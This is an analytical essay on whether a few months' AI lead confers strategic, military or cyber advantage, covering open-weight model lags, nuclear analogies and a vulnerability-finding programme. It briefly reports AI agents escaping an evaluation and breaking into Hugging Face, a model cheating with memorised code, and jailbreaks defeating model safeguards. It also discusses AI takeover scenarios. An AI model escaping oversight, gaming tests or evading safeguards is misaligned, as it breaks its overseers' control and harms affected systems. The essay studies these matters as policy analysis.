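A rival that can rent the best released model as a research assistant still avoids the open-weight lag, so its tools trail the leader's only by the gap between the leader's internal and released models. But the leader controls this access and can withdraw it, as Anthropic did for foreign nationals in June. A Chinese laboratory cannot count on American models for its research, so near-frontier open weights remain its fallback.

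Keeping a model internal also becomes more valuable to the leader as research accelerates. The first of the unreleased models in METR's review finished training in July and was still unavailable to customers in early November. If research moves twice as fast, three months of exclusive use bring as much progress as six months did before. If a laboratory's best model earns more by speeding up its research than by serving customers, the laboratory has a reason to stop selling it, and followers would then have to do their research with older models.

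## Could a state turn a short lead into lasting power?

A lead of a few months could give a state lasting power if technology were advancing dozens of times faster than usual, or if the leader's AI could disable a rival's forces, including its nuclear weapons, with little new hardware. Public evidence from late 2026 supports neither condition. If either became true, rivals who noticed would have strong reasons to steal the model, sabotage it or threaten war before the leader could benefit.

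### How a few months might be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", whether or not the holder uses them. He argues that whether the leading project gains one depends on how long AI takes to go from human ability to far beyond it, compared with how far the second project trails the first. If the transition takes days, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far enough ahead.

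If the transition to superintelligence takes about a year, a short lead may or may not be decisive. In Bostrom's example, AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A leader six months ahead would reach strong superintelligence while the follower was still three months short of the crossover. If the lead were two months, the follower would already be a month past it. So in this example a lead is probably decisive only if it is longer than the three months between the crossover and strong superintelligence.

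The durations are invented, but leads of this size are realistic. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important, and found that the gap between the two countries ranged from one month for human spaceflight to 60 months for missiles with several independently targeted warheads.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a short lead could be decisive even without such a sprint. He assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. In the industrial era, he thought, a country 30 years ahead of everybody else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At ten to a hundred times the speed, 30 years shrinks to between three years and just under four months. In general,

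speed-up needed = 360 months / lead in months

| Lead | Speed-up at which it equals 30 years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 90 times |
| 6 months | 60 times |
| 9 months | 40 times |
| 12 months | 30 times |
| 36 months | 10 times |

No country has ever had a 30-year lead over all its rivals, so the starting point is a guess. The required speed-ups are also far beyond anything measured. METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, so four months would bring about as much progress as eight did previously. That estimate covers only AI research at one company, so it is weak evidence of how fast anyone can develop weapons.

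Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument. He had pictured a leader that uses everybody's published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so its stock of secrets keeps growing. But the leader's lead in time can shrink even as that stock grows, because its rivals may also be finding ideas faster. Suppose the leader has 40 secret ideas and its rival finds ten a month, which puts the leader four months ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival finds 100 a month and catches up on those 40 in 12 days. The leader would need 400 secret ideas to stay four months ahead, and it won't have them if most of the progress it relies on is public. Kokotajlo still thought that a project responsible for about 30% of the relevant research could probably gain a decisive advantage.

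A state is better placed than a company to keep its inventions secret. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected that a company that hoards its inventions gives up the trade it needs to pay for chips, energy and other companies' technology. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the whole economy to fund a secret project. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. But in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he wrote that he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its capabilities changed rapidly.

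### Aschenbrenner's claim about months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar argument in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the advantage this would give to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 troops and destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that "mere months" might be enough if AI improves itself very rapidly.

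A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. At that pace, a lead of two or three years equals the 20- to 30-year lead in the Gulf War, but four months equals only a little over three years, which would hardly have decided that war. The claim about months therefore depends on a separate idea, that the leader would briefly have superhuman AI while its rival had only human-level AI. Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader could then shut down the rival's forces by hacking, or threaten the rival's leaders with small drone swarms, before deploying the technology widely.

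The Gulf War is also a generous comparison for the idea that a short lead can bring lasting power. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition spent months moving its forces into place, then bombed for more than five weeks before the ground war. Its victory freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years.

Lawfare, a national-security publication, noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his predictions. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* graded those predictions against evidence from mid-2026. It lists three as on track, but marks the prediction that open models would fade as clearly wrong and the one about decisive advantage as too early to judge. Its author used AI to write part of the post, so the grades deserve limited weight, but the lags measured since Aschenbrenner made his predictions plainly show that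 he was wrong about open models. He had expected American laboratories' better algorithms to become worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even 100 times larger, provided the laboratories kept them secret. Chinese laboratories have instead been publishing models a few months behind the best American ones.

### From a better model to a usable advantage

A better model changes the balance of power only after a state has noticed what it can do, decided to trust it, built it into weapons, intelligence or industry, acted, and survived the response. The table gives rough times for each step, some taken from documented cases and the rest estimated.

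| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the capability | Days, if officials work with the laboratory | Months, if they learn of it from a public release |
| Trust it | Weeks, if people can check the answers | Indefinite, if the model exceeds its instructions |
| Build it in | Months, for software on existing equipment | 4 to 14 years, for new submarines or aircraft |
| Act | Hours or days, through computer networks | Months, if forces have to move |
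| Survive the response | Days, if the rival cannot strike back | Years of sanctions, sabotage or war |

How far a state can trust a model depends on what it wants the model to do. Outside cryptographers assessed Anthropic's lattice attack in two weeks because a proof can be checked. Nobody can check in the same way whether an AI will run a military operation as instructed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over this kind of doubt, and a general would have at least as much reason to hesitate before relying on a model.

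Building a new AI capability into military systems is usually the slowest step. Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone video with AI, began in April 2017 and took eight months to reach real operations, even though the drones already existed. New hardware takes longer. The US Navy began developing the Polaris missile in its final form in December 1956, and the first submarine armed with it went on patrol in November 1960, which was very fast for a weapon of that kind. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the first squadron was declared ready in July 2015. Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy a new AI capability in weeks is therefore plausible for software on existing systems, but not for anything that requires manufacturing new hardware.

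Armies also have to learn to use what they receive. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) looked at how AI might affect four military contests, including hiding versus finding and quantity versus quality. They concluded that the US military might have to change important parts of how it operates to benefit from AI.

These delays don't erase a lead, because rivals face them too:

lead in fielded weapons = lead in AI + follower's conversion time − leader's conversion time

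If both sides need two years to turn a design into a weapon, a leader four months ahead in AI gets the weapon four months earlier. But if the follower needs only 18 months, it gets the weapon two months before the leader. A state with strong factories and a mediocre laboratory may therefore do better than one with the best model and slow procurement. While the leader is building the weapon, the follower can also find out about it and prepare.

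Nuclear retaliation is the hardest response to survive. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make a disarming strike possible, using sensors that locate the quietest submarines and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers satellite surveillance, missile defence in space and better-guided weapons, which rely on known technologies that are too expensive or slow to deploy at the necessary scale. AI could change that by automating most of the research and production engineering, but the attacker would still have to build and launch the satellites. The strike would also have to be nearly perfect, since a single surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities. A few months of exclusive access to a better model seems far too short for all this, unless AI had already transformed manufacturing.

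### What the atomic monopoly won

The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted 49 months, about eight times as long as a six-month lead in AI.

The atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much. It probably also made American promises to defend Western Europe more credible. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in June 1948. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, offering to give up its monopoly if nuclear materials were put under an international agency and the great powers had no veto over punishments for violations. Stalin rejected the plan, although his country was still years away from having a bomb.

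The United States gained so little from its nuclear monopoly partly because it had few bombs, only about 50 in mid-1948. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities early and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. The reply seems more convincing for the first years, when the United States had too few bombs to destroy a country that size.

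The American government also didn't want to use its advantage in this way. Prominent people, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated threatening or launching a first strike, but the government did neither. Bostrom lists reasons a human organisation might hold back, such as risk aversion, moral limits and confusion about what would happen next. He thinks an AI acting for itself might be less restrained.

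The American lead in thermonuclear weapons was shorter. The United States tested its first full-scale device on 1 November 1952, but it was the size of a building and no aircraft could carry it. Nine months later, on 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion and was designed for a bomber. By a stricter standard, the lead lasted three years, until the Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb like the American one in November 1955. By either standard, the United States gained no lasting control over its rival, because the Soviet Union already had atomic bombs to defend itself with.

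### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI can spread through a military much faster than nuclear bombs could. The United States needed years to make enough plutonium and uranium for a large arsenal, but a laboratory can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it controls within hours. If the model is useful for software tasks, such as analysing intercepted messages, the leader could have the equivalent of a full arsenal almost at once. The number of chips limits how many copies can run, but those chips already exist.

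A rival that stole the leading model's weights could erase a four-month lead in an afternoon, because it would have the finished product and need only chips to run it. By contrast, Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project obtained valuable information about the bomb, but their government still needed reactors and uranium to build one.

The bomb's effect was also obvious after one explosion, while nobody knows how a new model would perform against a rival's hidden defences. This uncertainty should discourage an attack and would make it harder for the leader to win concessions through threats.

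### Rivals would not wait

A rival that expects to become defenceless has good reasons to act early. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a superpower would threaten to sabotage another's AI project rather than let it turn a lead into dominance. They call the standoff that could result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja point out that large data centres are hard to hide or put underground, that most laboratories have poor security, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They also recommend that states signal in advance what would provoke them, escalate gradually from mild to severe sabotage, and let each other verify their activities.

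Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous AI research could turn those months into an enormous gap. David Abecassis thinks such research might finish within days or weeks, before anybody could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years.

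Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state that stops its programme is certain to lose it, while a state that ignores the threat loses it only if the attack succeeds. This is a strong objection to MAIM as a way of stopping the race, but it does less to show that a short lead would last, because sabotage only has to delay the leader. A four-month lead disappears if an attack shuts down the leader's main data centres for four months while the rival keeps working. The leader might retaliate in kind, and then the state with better protected or more widely spread computers would win.

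Rivals must also know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold notes that another country's progress is difficult to observe, and the internal gap makes it more so. A leader that keeps its model hidden may therefore escape sabotage, but preparations to use it on a large scale would be much harder to hide.

Fear of a decisive lead can be dangerous even if the lead isn't decisive. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they faced threats of this size, and favours mutual restraint over threats of sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see a similar danger in a race driven by the belief that whoever is first will gain an overwhelming advantage. They would make the AI industry more resilient, borrowing from the measures that stabilised the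 Cold War nuclear rivalry. If even modest advantages in resilience could let a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead afterwards, as a later RAND report suggests, being first would matter less than those racing assume.

### What public weights change

Public near-frontier weights give rivals a more advanced starting point for their response. A country with no AI laboratory might be five years behind the leader if it had to develop everything itself. If technology were moving ten times as fast as usual, those five years would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, a wider gap than the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. If the country could download a model six months behind the leader's best, and had enough chips and people to use it, the gap would equal five years of ordinary progress. Public weights help China less, because its own laboratories make many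 of these models.

Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, the main remaining differences are computing power and data. More groups would then be close to the state of the art, and any one of them would be less likely to monopolise the benefits. Publishing weights alone has a smaller effect, because a rival must still work out how to build the next model.

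Public weights also limit what the leader can achieve by sabotage. The leader could destroy a rival's training cluster and delay its next model, but couldn't remove copies of the current model from other data centres. The rival could keep using those copies to repair its systems, analyse intelligence and design weapons.

None of this gives the rival an ability that only the leader's model has. Suppose the secret model can find a flaw in the systems that control the rival's missiles, and no public model can. The rival might run thousands of copies of a public model and still miss the flaw. It would then need other protection, such as keeping the missiles off computer networks or putting some on submarines. According to a summary of *My takeaways from AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025), open models would lag too far behind in a rapid transition to check the leader. That follows if the lag stays fixed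 in months while the leader's progress accelerates.

### When the argument goes through

The general case for racing rests on several premises, and *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats the claim that some AI technology could give a superpower a decisive advantage as only one of them. Turning a lead of a few months into lasting power requires more. The leader's margin over public models must become very large before rivals catch up, either through a sprint shorter than the lead or through a speed-up of the size in the table above. The leader must be able to use that margin quickly, mostly with equipment already in service. It must understand and trust the new capability while its rivals remain unaware or unable to interfere, and it must prevent nuclear retaliation. Its government must also be willing to act and to keep suppressing every rival that tries to catch up.

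The conditions tend to occur together, so multiplying a small probability for each would understate the danger. An AI good enough to pull ahead of every public model in three months might also plan the operation, speed up the factories and protect its own weights. But the available evidence shows that research pace has doubled at one company and that open models are usually three to six months behind. There is no public sign of anything that could disarm a nuclear power. On that evidence, a few months' lead would give a state useful intelligence and some bargaining power, but its rivals would survive and catch up.

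Lasting power could also come without an attack. *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes how feedback could widen an initial economic lead, making it harder and harder for followers to restore the balance. This route avoids nuclear retaliation and gives rivals less excuse for sabotage. But it is much slower, so the leader would have to stay ahead for years while its competitors built their own industries on downloaded models.

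## What do a few months buy in cyber attack and defence?

A lead of four to seven months gives defenders enough time to find thousands of flaws in important software, but too little to fix most of them and get the fixes to users. The value of a short lead is easier to measure in cyber security than elsewhere, because researchers can test open-weight and closed models on the same simulated attacks and count the flaws that defenders fix with early access. By late 2026 the lead had stopped protecting people who install updates slowly, since attackers could use a downloadable model to turn a published fix into an attack on anyone who hadn't installed it.

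### Preparation time

A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief exploit it, so it matters who gets the model first. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the term "preparation time" for the interval in which defenders can use a capability before attackers can get it without safeguards. For any one defender,

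preparation time = date attackers get an equal model without safeguards − date the defender gets the model

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the same interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper, and a task that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Keeping an ability such as hacking a power grid away from criminals forever would therefore mean policing more and more people and machines. Toner would rather use the interval to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive tools with the best models and plan for recovery after an attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* made a similar case in 2024 for adaptation as a complement to limits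 on the models themselves.

Toner thinks governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases somewhat, or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that defenders start sooner. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, for example if somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Preparation time also depends on the closed model's safeguards. If attackers can get around them, that time ends when the model goes on general sale, months before any open-weight model matches it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, testers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred in two closed models, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.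 The developer of a closed model can at least repair such weaknesses after release.

### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability or analysing a program without its source code. Their difficulty ranges from suitable for a technically minded beginner to suitable for someone with ten years' experience, and each model gets five attempts at each task. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. The range that AISI reports on in most detail has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

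On the narrow tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. On the range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Epoch AI published its own estimate in October, using a version of its capabilities index for cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 scores the same as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

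| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None tested; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

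AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. A model may also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step. The ranges have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well on them might fail against a well-run company. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are.

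The two organisations tested different models on different tasks and seem to have counted from different days, so the rise in the measured lag from four months in July to six or seven in October may not mean that the lag grew. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), compares "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from six to seven months before, which would put those closed models in March or April. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so on that reading its lag at release was four or five months, well within AISI's range.

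The evidence that the lag had shrunk before July is slightly better. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. But the earlier figure comes from internal evaluations that AISI has not published in detail, and the later one could change with a single release. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in cyber skills that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

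Extra computation can more than make up for a lag of this size. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task a model can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trailed by about 5.7 months. This implies that open models can manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex process ten million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If open-weight models gain as much from extra computation, an attacker who runs an older model for longer could outdo a defender who runs the newest one sparingly. The older model is usually cheaper too. On tasks that both solved reliably,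 AISI put the cost at $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' list prices.

### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos?

In July 2026 Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said that GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude at detecting one common type of flaw, but he thought no open-weight model was close to Claude Mythos Preview at turning a flaw into a working attack, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the next month. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

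In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic gains commercially if customers distrust open models, but other testers have found similarly weak safeguards. When SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks, the model refused none of them.

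GLM-5.3 probably still trails Mythos Preview at long attacks. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 multistage scenarios at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but Mythos Preview had already completed both of AISI's ranges. In a separate Irregular test of finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 used code memorised from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. Closed models do this too, so scores on well-known software may exaggerate how well any model finds flaws in unfamiliar programs.

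### What early access bought

Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview before anyone else. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April 2026, gave the model to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and five other launch partners, and to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The independent developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

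An organisation's preparation time depended on when Anthropic gave it access to Mythos Preview. The table is based on the assumption that GLM-5.3 was the first model to match Mythos Preview without effective safeguards. If GLM-5.3 still falls short, every organisation had longer to prepare than the table shows.

| Group | Earliest access | Time until GLM-5.3's release in August |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners and the first 40 or so others | 7 April, some of them weeks before | About 4 to 5 months |
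| The next 150 or so organisations | 2 June, after security checks | At most 2 to 3 months |
| Everyone else | Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards against misuse | 2 to 3 months, with a restricted model |

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If GLM-5.3 belongs to that class, Z.ai took less than three months.

By 22 May, the early partners and Anthropic had identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

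Firefox allows a rare comparison between models released about two months apart. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks of work with Mozilla, which then shipped the fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148, according to Anthropic. The later model, Mythos Preview, found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. This twelvefold increase may partly reflect a difference in effort between the two searches. Even so, the newer model was clearly very valuable to Mozilla, which had the staff to fix the vulnerabilities it found.

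### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

The maintainers of smaller open-source projects, many of them volunteers, have had a much harder time. By late May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects and flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities as serious. Human reviewers checked 1,752 and confirmed 1,587 were real and 1,094 serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

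The time needed for a single repair would fit easily into the lag. A serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing details, so that users can update. So

time from report to publication = 14 + 45 = 59 days

which is about two months, compared with a lag of four to seven. A flaw reported in the first week of a four-month window leaves time to spare, but one reported in the last month probably reaches attackers' models before it reaches every user. The 45 days are also only a convention. Anthropic's updates on the project do not give the time that users actually took to install the repairs, which is the figure that would show how much protection early access bought.

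The backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities is a bigger problem than the time each repair takes. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings listed 37,966 possible vulnerabilities and 217 fixes, with only 15 of the fixes added since early September. Patrick Garrity of the security vendor VulnCheck calls this "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). His comparison is harsher than the data justify, because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of the findings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, maintainers had received about 5,080 reports, excluding those Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. They had fixed about 4% of those 5,080. Garrity also counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, so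 the ledger may be missing some fixes. It also doesn't cover repairs that partners made to their own code.

The ledger records 217 fixes in seven months, or 31 a month. At that pace, clearing the remaining 4,866 reports would take about 13 years, and even if the true pace were twice as fast, it would take more than six. Many of these reports will turn out not to need a fix, but someone still has to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had to read 34 reports to determine that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Another two or three months of exclusive access to a better bug-finder would have added more reports to the queue than it cleared, unless the same model also did much of the checking and repair.

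Organisations that own their code can move faster because they can approve their own repairs. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product for companies, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale and weaker than Mythos Preview. That was nearly ten times as many fixes as the ledger recorded in seven months, although the companies' bugs may have been easier.

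Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities he traced to Anthropic, and doubts that the flaws were ever as dangerous as the company implied. He may be right, but the number could also be low because Mozilla and others fixed the flaws before criminals found them. Nobody can tell how many of the flaws criminals would have found otherwise.

### When the fix helps the attacker

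A software fix protects only the people who install it. Publishing it can make everyone else less safe, because it reveals that a flaw exists. Attackers have always tried to strike before people install a fix, but turning a fix into a working attack used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos Preview could often do this by itself, for both Firefox and Windows.

In October Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had also turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six versions of the browser in a controlled test. The fixes were public, but Mozilla had not yet sent them to the browser's more than 200 million users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

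This result makes the lead over public models largely irrelevant for this kind of attack. An attacker who starts from a published fix does not need the best model, only one good enough to use the hint, and anyone can now download such a model. If the best closed model pulled a further year ahead tomorrow, GLM-5.3 would still be able to do what it did in the test. A user's safety depends instead on

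exposure = date the user installs the fix − date the fix becomes public

If a user's browser updates itself within a day of each release, most of this interval is the developer's delay in shipping the fix. A hospital that tests every update for two months before installing it has an interval of at least two months, whichever company or country has the strongest model.

Project Glasswing has probably increased this danger for slow organisations, at least for now, because it has led developers to publish far more fixes. Palo Alto Networks included over five times its usual number of patches in one release. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of an interim period in which people find vulnerabilities quickly and patch them slowly. It advises developers to ship fixes sooner and network owners to test and install them faster. It also recommends measures that work even when a patch is late, such as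 stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and logs detailed enough to reveal a break-in. In *a year to fix security*, written soon after the release of a smaller version of GLM-5.3, the programmer jyn likewise thought that the industry could now find and repair flaws fast enough, and that deploying the fixes was the hard part.

A lead can still help defenders with flaws that nobody has published. Mozilla could fix its 271 bugs before any public model was likely to find them. But users are protected only once the update reaches them, and a better model does little to speed up a hospital's testing of updates.

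### Should defenders want open weights?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j said Hugging Face turned to open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

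Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He says attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He also says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

A company under attack can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, and the developer cannot withdraw the model or refuse a request halfway through. Open weights also reach defenders whom the early-access programmes leave out. Glasswing had invited about 200 organisations by June, but Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Open models can also cost less. In November tests by the evaluation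 company Vals, an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of simulated network attacks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's restricted cyber model. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with an OpenAI model, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Vals' chief executive, Ryan Krishnan, thinks such prices give security staff a strong reason to use open models.

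Criminals benefit from the same advantages. The security firm Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for near-frontier security work, but hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around its restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, with far more AI expertise than most companies, so its success is weak evidence of what a school or a small hospital could do with a downloaded model.

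Papadatos probably has the better argument about new releases, and Delangue about models that are already public. Restricting a new model for a few more months would give defenders time they could use. Once the weights are public, attackers have them for good, so discouraging defenders from using the model only weakens the defence. Wider access to closed models would meet part of the defenders' need without giving attackers the weights. Anthropic says that in October it opened its strongest models to more security professionals through a programme with three levels of access.

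Developers of open-weight models can also give defenders some warning. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is about the average time it takes to write one patch, which leaves no time to install it before the weights are released.

American policy has so far concentrated on closed models. The White House's voluntary testing framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately assesses some open-weight models. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, though significantly weaker than the best closed American models. It published a similar assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September,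 after the model's August release. Amodei has written that open models may be riskier but that all powerful models should undergo safety tests, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A voluntary American framework could not compel a Chinese developer to join, but it could include American companies that publish weights, such as Nvidia.

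## Does national advantage come from wide adoption instead?

Over decades, a country probably gains more from using AI widely than from having the best model a few months before anyone else. Earlier technologies followed that pattern, and public weights make it more likely for AI because they give every country a near-frontier model. There is still little evidence from AI itself. Surveys differ on whether the United States or China uses it more, and most firms in a large 2026 survey reported no effect on profits. Wide use would also do little to protect a country against a rival whose lead kept growing.

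### Ding's theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, whoever invented them. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and combines well with other inventions, so it can raise productivity across most of the economy. Ding thinks long-run growth eventually pays for military and diplomatic power.

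The rival theory is that a country rises by being the first to dominate a few new, fast-growing industries and earning near-monopoly profits from them. A government that believes this will guard its key inventions and fund elite researchers. If Ding is right, it should instead train a very large number of competent engineers, because they fit new technology into ordinary businesses. According to the summary of Ding's book in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), broad adoption across many sectors decides which nations become prominent.

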